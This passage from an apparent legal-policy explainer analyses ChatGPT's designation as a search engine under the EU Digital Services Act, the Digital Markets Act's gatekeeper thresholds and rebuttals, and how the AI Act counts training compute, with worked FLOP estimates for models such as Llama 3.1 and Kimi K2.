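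Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users do provide information in their prompts, and that ChatGPT stores it. This reading may satisfy the definition, but it would also make hosts of many ordinary services, such as an online tax calculator that saves its users' entries. The argument also relies on the prompts, although much of the public concern is about ChatGPT's answers.

Verfassungsblog also uses economic figures to support the legal classification. Publishers expect traffic from search to fall by 43% over three years, and people click through from chatbots 95.7% less often than from traditional search. Article 33 requires only the right kind of service and enough users for designation, whereas the article treats a finding of systemic risks as necessary. The figures are more relevant to the risk assessment that follows designation, which has to cover media pluralism. The article accepts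 that designation is expensive, citing estimates from $150 million to €260 million a year for one large platform.

OpenAI would have some difficulty arguing in court that ChatGPT's search feature isn't a search engine. It has published user numbers for the feature under the DSA's rules. According to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), both OpenAI and the Commission had also treated ChatGPT as subject to the basic rules for search engines since 2024. OpenAI could more plausibly dispute how much of ChatGPT the designation covers.

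### Why the Commission did not call it a platform

Under the "safe harbour" rule, hosting services are not liable for illegal content that users store with them if they don't know about it and act once they do. The Next Web argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have suggested that its answers were third-party content, giving OpenAI a defence against claims over what its model writes.

That risk seems smaller than the article suggests. The safe harbour protects a host only for information that users provide, so a designation based on custom GPTs would have protected OpenAI for its users' instructions and files but not automatically for the model's answers. Similarly, Zalando is both a platform and a retailer, and its platform status doesn't make its own product descriptions user-provided information. The search engine label doesn't completely avoid the problem either, because OpenAI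 could try the same defence if search engines are hosting services, as Lorente and Gardhouse maintain.

### Do the duties cover ordinary conversations?

OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT's search features, but the Commission lists the designated service simply as "ChatGPT". Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 figure that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of prompts.

The share of people who never search is probably much smaller. If every prompt had a 46% chance of triggering a search, someone who sent five prompts in a month would have a 95% chance of triggering at least one (1 − 0.54⁵). Real use is less random, since some people only ask for help with writing, but most regular users probably count as search users. The dispute is therefore mainly about which of their conversations the duties cover.

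On a narrow reading, the duties apply only when ChatGPT searches. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a local election. The DSA should cover a request for the candidates' names, but it may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for, even though misinformation could appear in either.

Earlier designations offer some support for this reading. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service. The Commission was more explicit about WhatsApp. *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (European Commission, 2026) also uses the term "hybrid service", but it counts only the Channels feature, which lets people broadcast to a wide audience, as a platform and excludes private messages and calls.

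ChatGPT is harder to divide than WhatsApp. A WhatsApp user chooses between posting to a channel and writing to a friend, and the DSA excludes private messages because they don't reach the public. ChatGPT users type everything into the same box, and the system can determine automatically whether to search. A single conversation may include answers with and without web results, and the same model may write both. The Commission also announced no limit for ChatGPT like the one it set for WhatsApp.

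The DSA's risk rules let the Commission look beyond ChatGPT's search function. Article 34 requires a provider to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could be such a system. They argue that even if it isn't, OpenAI would have to examine how its model selects, ranks and cites sources, because this affects the information search users receive. PPC Land reports that the Commission's powers to investigate also extend to related systems.

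This argument works best for risks that the search and chat functions share. If a model has a political bias or gives dangerous medical advice, OpenAI can hardly assess its search answers without testing the model. The argument is harder to apply to emotional dependency, which may develop over months of personal conversation without a single search. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, told Politico that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine" and that the strongest duties do not cover dependency and manipulative design.

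The Commission's announcement gives some reason to expect a broader approach. It lists effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being among the risks that the newly designated services must assess, but the list covers all three services, so it doesn't settle the question for ChatGPT. The Commission has already used the DSA against addictive design at Meta, and Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now wants it to examine ChatGPT's design in the same way.

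OpenAI began showing ads to some European users in August 2026, so its risk assessment and public ad archive will have to cover those ads. Researchers without vetted status will also have a right to publicly accessible data on ChatGPT's interface.

### AI features and other assistants

The duties of a designated platform or search engine apply to the whole service, including any AI features its provider adds, even if those features have fewer than 45 million users of their own. The Commission's investigation of Grok on X is based on this principle. The Commission source who compared ChatGPT to a search engine told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is. A provider must also assess the risks before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them.

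The same applies to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows in its search results. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using the DSA's data access rules to investigate whether the summaries harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. Research cited by Lorente and Gardhouse found that Google users who saw an AI summary were about half as likely to click on a link as those who did not.

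These rules can treat the same model differently depending on how a company offers it. A chatbot with 1 million users inside a designated social network comes under the top-tier duties, but a separate app with 44 million users does not, even if both run on the same model. AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* presents case studies of Microsoft's Copilot within a search engine, Gemini within Google's services and ChatGPT as a separate application, and identifies shortcomings in both the DSA and the AI Act.

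ChatGPT is the only AI assistant that the Commission has designated in its own right. Its November 2026 list has no separate entry for Gemini, Copilot, Anthropic's Claude or Perplexity. Google Search and Bing are on the list, so the duties cover Gemini and Copilot features built into those search engines. The separate apps would each have to qualify on their own user numbers. The list gives figures only for designated services, so it doesn't show how close the other assistants are to 45 million users.

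If web search makes ChatGPT a search engine, other assistants that search the open web probably are too, and their providers may have to publish user numbers even if they are far below the threshold for designation. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon, advises companies to look at what their products do rather than what they call them. It quotes Henna Virkkunen as saying that the Commission "will not hesitate" to designate any platform that meets the threshold.

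Being classed as a search engine can also have advantages. According to Search Engine Journal, a July 2026 decision under the DMA can give a chatbot that searches the web access to Google's search data, if the chatbot meets the DMA's own definition of a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI could one day become a gatekeeper itself, but that would require a separate test.

### What designation now changes under the AI Act

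Since July 2026, a DSA designation has also affected who enforces the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act to give the AI Office exclusive responsibility for two groups of AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots.

The first group consists of AI systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or corporate group, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and products that have their own safety rules. The second consists of AI systems that are, or form part of, a designated platform or search engine. ChatGPT belongs to both groups because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models, and because ChatGPT has been designated as a search engine.

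The second group matters more for a platform that uses another company's model. Suppose a marketplace with 40 million users adds a shopping assistant built on such a model. National authorities would normally supervise the assistant under the AI Act. If the marketplace grows and the Commission designates it, supervision passes to the AI Office, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The AI Office supervises the companies that provide these systems, but it supervises companies that use them only if they belong to the same corporate group as the provider.

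The amendment doesn't change the test for models with systemic risk. Being used by a designated service doesn't put a model in the AI Act's upper tier, and the models behind ChatGPT are still classified under the separate rules on capability and compute.

Recital 32 of the amending regulation makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit the "first point of entry" for examining AI in a designated service. The Commission's DSA staff may ask the AI Office for its opinion, and the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The authorities must take into account any fines already imposed for the same conduct, so that the total remains proportionate.

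This arrangement should reduce duplicate work, but that depends on how much the DSA assessment covers. If OpenAI assesses only ChatGPT's search function, the assessment will miss most of the risks in its other conversations. The AI Act may not fill that gap, because it defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, and people can become emotionally dependent on much simpler chatbots. The recital also requires the company's agreement before officials use information obtained under one law to enforce the other.

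## Gatekeepers: turnover, users and designation below the thresholds

The DMA has its own test for gatekeepers, so OpenAI's status under the DSA doesn't make it one. Article 3, in the consolidated text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires a gatekeeper to have a significant impact on the EU's internal market, to provide a core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users, and to have a position that is entrenched and durable or likely to become so in the near future.

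These conditions are hard to measure, so Article 3 gives numbers for each and presumes that a company which reaches them meets the condition.

| Condition | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The company must also offer the same core platform service in at least three member states |
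| Important gateway | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| Entrenched and durable position | Both user numbers reached in each of the last three financial years |

A company can meet the financial test through either turnover or market value, but it must also meet all the other thresholds before the presumption applies in full. A service with 200 million end users but only 9,000 business users does not meet them all. The financial figures cover the whole corporate group, whereas the user figures cover one service. A new Microsoft product therefore meets the financial test from its launch, while a start-up with the same product may take years to do so.

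Business users, such as shops on a marketplace, use the service to provide goods or services to end users. In April 2025 the European Commission ended the designation of Facebook Marketplace because it had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024, which put it below the threshold. Meta had taken steps to limit commercial selling there, so companies have some control over whether they reach the threshold.

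### What counts as a core platform service

The DMA's closed list of core platform services covers online intermediation services (such as marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants and cloud computing. It also includes online advertising, but only if the company provides at least one of the other services. The main businesses of Netflix and Visa aren't on the list, so they can't make either company a gatekeeper, however large they are.

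The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counted seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services in April 2026. The gatekeepers were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. None of the services was a virtual assistant or a cloud service.

How a service is defined affects its user numbers. Apple argued that its app stores for different devices were separate services, which would have meant counting their users separately. The General Court rejected this in July 2026 because all the stores connect app developers with end users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). By contrast, the Commission treated the iPad's operating system as separate from the iPhone's, and the iPad system alone had too few end users to meet the threshold.

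A company that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which must then designate it within 45 working days. If the company doesn't notify and then fails to answer a request for information, the Commission can designate it using the information it already has. The Commission must review each gatekeeper's status at least every three years, and it can change or repeal a designation sooner if the facts change.

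### Arguing against the numbers

A company can argue in its notification that its service, exceptionally, fails one of the three conditions despite meeting the thresholds. The Commission can reject these arguments within the 45 working days if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. If they do, it may open a market investigation and must designate the company if the company still can't prove its case.

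Recital 23 of the DMA limits what a company may argue to avoid designation. It can point to the number of member states it operates in, how far its user numbers exceed the thresholds, how important the service is compared with others of its kind, and how long it has met the thresholds. The Commission must disregard arguments about how to define the market, which are central to ordinary competition cases, and claims that the company's conduct makes the market more efficient. For example, Apple can't rely on the argument that its control of the App Store protects people from malware.

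Of the 15 such rebuttals that the European Commission had received by April 2026, 12 succeeded, a high rate for an argument that is exceptional under the law. The Commission accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated five. The five investigations, into Apple's iMessage, Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service, and the social network X, all ended without a designation. But companies choose which services to contest, so the average notified service would probably do worse.

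The Commission accepted the argument that Gmail and Outlook.com were not important gateways despite their huge numbers of users, partly because email uses open standards. A shop can email a Gmail user from any provider, without an account or a contract with Google. In February 2024, the Commission also decided that Bing and iMessage were not important gateways, although both met the thresholds. Microsoft reports 119 million monthly EU users for Bing under the DSA, more than twice the user threshold for gatekeepers.

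ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, made different arguments and lost. It met the financial threshold through its worldwide market value, but argued that this value came mainly from China and was a poor measure of its impact in the EU. It also argued that TikTok was a challenger without the connected services that Meta and Alphabet have, that TikTok's users also used rival platforms, and that those rivals had successfully copied its short-video format.

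In *ByteDance v Commission* (T-1077/23), the General Court dismissed ByteDance's action in July 2024. It held that ByteDance's market value, together with TikTok's many EU users, reflected its financial strength and its potential to earn money from those users. TikTok had grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram since entering the EU market in 2018, though it may have been a challenger at that time. Its continued growth after Meta and Alphabet launched the competing video services Reels and Shorts undermined the claim that its position was fragile.

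Google argued that businesses could reach Gmail users without going through Google. ByteDance argued mainly that other companies were stronger, which doesn't help a business whose customers are on TikTok. ByteDance decides how TikTok's recommendation system ranks videos and on what terms businesses can advertise, so a shop can't reach users on TikTok from a rival service the way it can email Gmail users from another provider.

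ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice (C-627/24 P). On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi proposed that the Court dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi would require a company to show a "high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is wrong. This is stricter than ByteDance's view that doubts should be enough, but less strict than one might infer from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". The opinion isn't binding. It covers only part of the appeal because the Court did not ask for advice on the rest. There was no sign of a judgment by early December.

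### Designating a service that misses the numbers

Article 3(8) lets the Commission designate a company that misses one or more of the thresholds but meets all three underlying conditions. The Commission must first carry out a market investigation. It can consider factors such as the company's size, user numbers and access to data, network effects (which make a service more useful as more people join), the difficulty of switching to a rival, and the advantages the company gains from its other businesses. No presumption applies on this route, so the Commission has to establish that the conditions are met.

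The Commission first used this power in April 2024, for Apple's iPadOS. The case was fairly easy, because iPadOS narrowly missed the threshold of 45 million end users in the EU and had about 11 times the required number of business users. The Commission found that the number of end users was likely to rise. It also found that Apple's other products discouraged people from switching to another tablet system, and that developers, especially of games, needed to reach iPad owners.

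None of the large cloud computing providers notified a service in 2023, saying they did not meet the thresholds. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, cites a Bloomberg report that most of the providers' business comes from contracts with other companies, which makes individual users hard to count. For example, if a travel company runs its website on Amazon Web Services (AWS), its customers may depend on AWS without having an account there.

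The Commission opened investigations into AWS and Microsoft Azure on 18 November 2025, told both companies in June 2026 that it expected to designate them, and designated them on 8 December. According to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, they are the two largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. Businesses in sectors such as healthcare and finance need them to run services for consumers, and the providers' proprietary technology makes it hard for those businesses to leave. The Commission added that the providers' large investments in AI reinforce this dependence.

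Amazon will challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft has criticised the Commission for overlooking Google Cloud's growing power (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). Kirkwood gives worldwide market shares of 28% for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google Cloud. Azure and Google Cloud are treated differently although their shares are only seven percentage points apart, and Article 3(8) sets no market share at which a provider qualifies. Microsoft's complaint points to a real weakness of this route, because companies can't predict the result as easily as they can with fixed thresholds. However, leaving out Google Cloud doesn't show that the Commission was wrong about Azure.

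AWS and Azure must comply within six months, by about 8 June 2027. Kirkwood expects the rules on switching between software services and on moving data to apply directly, but notes that few of the DMA's other rules were written with cloud services in mind. A third investigation is examining whether the DMA's rules suit cloud computing. Its report is due by May 2027, so the two companies may have to comply only weeks after the Commission says whether the rules need changing.

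### Companies that are not yet entrenched

The DMA also allows the Commission, after a market investigation, to designate a company that meets the first two conditions and is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be in the near future. The Commission can then apply only some of the rules to that company. Under Article 17(4), these can include letting businesses offer better prices elsewhere, giving rival services access to an operating system or assistant, and letting users move their data. They do not include the bans on favouring the company's own products and on combining personal data.

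This rule is meant to stop a company from using unfair methods to secure its position, without giving it all the duties of an established gatekeeper. By the time it reviewed the DMA in April 2026, the European Commission had never used the rule, but it said that it kept the possibility in mind when monitoring candidates. To use it, the Commission would have to predict which company will dominate a changing market, and a wrong prediction could burden a company that rivals would soon have overtaken.

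### How the DMA applies to AI

Generative AI isn't on the list of core platform services, so a chatbot has to qualify as one of the listed services. AI features inside a designated service are already covered. For example, Alphabet has to ensure that AI Overviews in Google Search comply with the DMA, and Microsoft has let users open other AI services with the Copilot key on their keyboards.

In the consultation for the review, many respondents wanted the Commission to enforce the existing rules strictly, while others asked it to add generative AI to the list. A smaller group, including gatekeepers, said that competition in AI was strong and new rules would be premature. Some respondents wanted to shorten the three-year period because AI services grow so quickly. The Commission concluded that the DMA did not need revising, but said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual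 assistants.

Outside experts disagree about how far the DMA should reach. Peters (2026), in *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’*, presents a study for the technology industry association CCIA that favours ordinary competition law. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, warns that AI could quickly make the DMA outdated. The law firm Hausfeld, in *Regulating artificial intelligence*, accepts that competition law is more flexible but wants regulators to test the DMA's application to AI as far as possible. Competition law can reach conduct that the DMA does not list, but it usually applies after harm has begun, which is a serious drawback in a fast-growing market.

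ChatGPT fits the DMA's definition of a search engine somewhat better than the DSA's. The DMA borrows its definition from an earlier EU law that refers to a "digital service" and does not require an intermediary service, so the objection that ChatGPT writes its own answers is weaker here. The DMA's definition of search results also expressly includes "a direct answer". The Commission would still have to decide whether answers produced without a web search count.

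A virtual assistant is software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. A chatbot that only answers questions doesn't qualify, but one that books a hotel through another company's app probably does. The category will fit chatbots better as they take on more such tasks.

### Could OpenAI become a gatekeeper?

OpenAI should easily meet the first condition. A share sale in October 2025 valued it at $500 billion, several times the required €75 billion, and the DMA accepts a fair market value for unlisted companies. ChatGPT is available across the EU. The ByteDance judgment suggests that OpenAI would meet the condition even if it showed that most of its value comes from outside the EU.

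Whether ChatGPT meets the second condition depends on its category. Its search features had 185.6 million monthly users under the DSA's counting rules, so it should exceed the DMA's threshold of 45 million even though the DMA counts users differently. For search engines, the DMA's annex counts businesses whose websites are in the index, which makes the threshold of 10,000 easy to reach. OpenAI could object that ChatGPT relies partly on other companies' indexes. For virtual assistants, the annex counts developers who make their software available through the assistant, and 10,000 of them in the EU is much harder to reach. No company has ever notified the European Commission that a virtual assistant met the thresholds.

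OpenAI could also argue, as Microsoft did for Bing, that ChatGPT is not an important gateway despite its user numbers. People rarely click through from chatbots to websites, so OpenAI could say that few businesses reach customers through ChatGPT. This argument will weaken if more companies advertise or sell products there.

The third condition is the main obstacle. ChatGPT's search feature averaged only 11.2 million monthly EU users over the six months to 31 October 2024, so 2024 almost certainly can't count towards the three years. If OpenAI's financial year follows the calendar year and ChatGPT stays above both user thresholds, the three years would be 2025, 2026 and 2027. OpenAI would then have to notify the Commission by the end of February 2028, the Commission would have until about early May to designate it, and the duties would begin around November 2028.

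The Commission could start earlier by opening a market investigation and arguing that OpenAI will foreseeably become entrenched. It could point to ChatGPT's rapid growth and to stored conversations that users may not want to leave behind. OpenAI could reply that people can easily try Gemini or Claude, and that Google can promote its assistant through Android and its search engine. The cloud investigations took almost 13 months, so a similar one opened in January 2027 would end in early 2028, only a few months before a designation based on the quantitative thresholds. The main advantage of an investigation would be the option to impose a lighter set of duties.

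The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, has signalled further action on AI and cloud services, so more investigations may follow.

A company that mainly supplies models to other businesses is harder to bring under the DMA, however capable its models are. The cloud decisions show that a service can qualify without meeting the user thresholds, but cloud computing, unlike AI models, is on the DMA's list of core platform services. The Commission could try to classify paid access to a model as a cloud service, although the customer is buying the model's output more than computing power. Adding generative AI to the list would require a market investigation and then a change in the law approved by Parliament and the Council.

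## How training compute is counted for AI models

The AI Act can apply to a company that only supplies models to other businesses, because its tests depend on the model and not on the company's customers. Above 10^23 FLOP of training compute, the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose, so its provider has the basic duties in Article 53. Above 10^25 FLOP, the model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and so enters the upper tier. Parliament and the Council set the higher threshold in Article 51, while the lower one comes from non-binding Commission guidelines.

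### When a model is general-purpose

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality", handle a wide range of tasks and fit into many products, regardless of how the provider releases it. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

The definition doesn't specify how to measure generality or how many tasks are enough. Under Recital 98, a model should qualify if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a test they can apply themselves. A model is normally general-purpose if its training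 took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can turn a text description into images or video. The Commission gave most weight to language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number. A model with a billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) to reach the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Size alone is a poor guide to whether a model reaches it. Among the eight unnamed models that the Commission used to set the threshold, one with 3.8 billion parameters falls below it because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. Another has 600 million parameters but is above the threshold because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

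The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. It then raised the threshold tenfold and added the condition about output types, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Academic groups and non-profits had trained several models in its original sample only for research, and the Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. The threshold was still 10^23 in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites the research group Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that may be.

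A model can pass the Commission's test and still fall outside the legal definition, as several examples in the guidelines show.

| What the model does | Training compute | Passes the 10^23 test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on a broad range of text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Probably |
| Generates text, but can't do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 FLOP | No, too little compute | No |
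| Only transcribes speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Only generates music from prompts that include lyrics | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Only plays chess or video games | 10^24 FLOP | No, wrong type of output | No |
| Only models the weather | 10^24 FLOP | No, wrong type of output | No |

The exception also works the other way, so a model trained with less compute is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines give no example of such a model. These models could become more common as developers find ways to train capable models with less compute.

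### Why lawmakers chose compute

The upper tier is for models with the most advanced capabilities, which nobody can measure fully before release. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only once the model is on the market or businesses have started to use it. The recital calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and says the initial threshold should change with the technology.

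*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives several reasons for using compute. The first is that compute tracks capability. In Epoch AI's data on 231 language models, those trained with more compute are generally better at predicting the next word in a text. Compute also gives a rough forecast of a model's average score across many tasks, but it doesn't reliably predict its score on any one of them.

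Developers can also estimate the compute for a large training run before the model exists, because they have to reserve thousands of chips in advance. Outsiders can check the figure, at least in principle, from how much hardware the developer used, without seeing the model's design or data.

Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares developers with little money. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million. Lawmakers would have had to keep changing a threshold set in euros, because a given sum buys about 35% more compute each year. Developers also have no standard way to calculate training costs, and could disagree about whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

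### What goes into the total

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of compute, so the final training run is only part of the total. Under Recital 111, the total includes compute used for all activities and methods intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment. The recital gives three examples: pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data; synthetic data generation, in which an AI model produces training material; and fine-tuning, which adapts the model after pre-training.

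Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and they must count any compute that directly updates its parameters. If they build a model from the parameters of existing models, they should add the compute that went into those models.

The guidelines also list compute that providers can leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
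- evaluating the model or testing its safety;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which improve the model only through what the developers learn from them;
- training a "parent" model whose outputs then train a smaller one, a technique known as distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score another model's answers during training;
- repeating calculations to save memory.

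Generating synthetic data can add substantially to a model's training compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are private synthetic data from a larger model with 405 billion parameters. Generating them takes about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which brings the total to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

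But the company must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data that it threw away. If it kept only one token in ten, generation would take 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP and the total would rise to 1.08 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The compute used to train the larger model doesn't count in either case, even if it was several times the threshold. A company can therefore transfer some of a very large model's ability to a smaller one without counting most of the compute that produced that ability.

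Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse. They compare such data to text written by people, which adds nothing to the total however much work went into it. They also point out that a company that buys synthetic data may not know how much compute the seller used, so the rule could treat buyers differently from companies that make their own. These objections are practical, but the recital names synthetic data generation, as they acknowledge, so the Commission could hardly have ignored it.

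Their own proposal does count the compute used to generate data that depends on the current state of the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned from games against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from the move took only about 10^11. A count that left out the games would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Language models that learn to reason by generating and checking many answers raise the same issue, although the proportions may be very different.

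The proposal also counts compute differently from the guidelines when a model is built from several others. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each of which took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, as the specialised parts of a new one. Under the guidelines the total is at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, because combining models adds less capability than the total compute suggests. They admit that companies could use this rule to hide compute, and the guidelines are safer in that respect.

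The stages of training after pre-training have usually added little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of fine-tuning for Llama 3 405B, a model from the American company Meta, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For another model of the same size, training on preferences between answers took about 0.001%. Their share is growing as developers put more effort into reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its R1 model's training compute after pre-training.

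The guidelines treat all of a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, even after release. A provider that keeps training a model must therefore keep adding to its compute total, and the model could cross the threshold while already on the market. The recital mentions only work "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that training after release doesn't count. The guidelines' reading makes more sense, because otherwise a company could release a model just below the threshold and then continue training it.

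The guidelines count compute more narrowly for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. For a model without systemic risk, they include only compute that directly updates its parameters, so compute used to generate synthetic data is excluded.

### Estimating compute from the model's architecture

Providers can choose how to estimate their compute. The guidelines describe two methods. The first uses the model's architecture and the amount of training data:

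C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This matches the training compute that Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and is almost four times the threshold. The formula leaves out some calculations whose number depends on the length of the texts. When Erben and colleagues included them, the figure rose to only 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

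In a "dense" model such as Llama 3.1, every parameter is used to process every token. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active at a time. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot AI trained it on about 15.5 trillion tokens, almost as many as Llama 3.1. If only the active parameters are counted, the formula gives 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12), or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a third of the threshold.

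Using all of Kimi K2's parameters would give about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the threshold. The guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but they give the formula only for dense models. For mixture-of-experts models, Erben and colleagues use the active parameters, which is correct because the Act counts operations and inactive parameters add none. The estimate for Kimi K2 covers only its main training run. Fine-tuning and private synthetic data would have to add another 7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the compute of that run, for the total to reach the threshold.

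The table compares these two models with others. The figures for the smaller models come from *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. The figures for the older models, GPT-3 and PaLM, come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 9 trillion | 5.4 × 10^22 | No | No |
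| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3 but took slightly more compute to train, because its developer used 120 times as much data. Outsiders can make these estimates only when a developer publishes both the parameter count and the amount of training data, and most leading companies don't.

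### Estimating compute from the hardware

The second method uses the chips that trained the model:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of peak speed they achieved. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips often wait for data or the results of other calculations. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models.

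*A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023, since updated) reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about 78 days on the 16,384 chips that Meta used. The guidelines give the H100 a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so at full speed the chips would have performed about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. A utilisation of 35% gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same result as the first method. Even the lowest typical utilisation, 20%, gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still above the threshold.

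Providers must count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips can typically do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer that switches to 8-bit may finish training in half the time, but the number of operations and the model's legal status stay the same. A provider using the hardware formula must therefore enter the chip's peak speed for the precision it used.

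The hardware method automatically counts all the computing the chips did, which makes it useful for complicated training methods. But it can't separate compute that counts from compute that doesn't if both ran on the same chips, and it misses any work done on another company's hardware. The architecture method can separate the stages of training, but the provider needs to know exactly what happened in each.

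One of the eight models in the guidelines shows how much the result can depend on the method. It has a billion parameters and took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The European Commission assumed 50% utilisation and estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For the architecture formula to give the same answer, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other model in the list with a known token count. The estimate in *UberWeb* for Llama-3.2-1B, which is the same size, is 12 times lower. Either the true utilisation was much lower than 50% or the hours included work that the architecture formula doesn't cover. The choice of method could decide whether a small model counts as general-purpose.

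Large gaps between the two methods seem to be unusual. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that providers report both estimates and use their geometric mean. If one method gave 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.12 × 10^25, the mean would be about 9.5 × 10^24, just under the threshold of 10^25.

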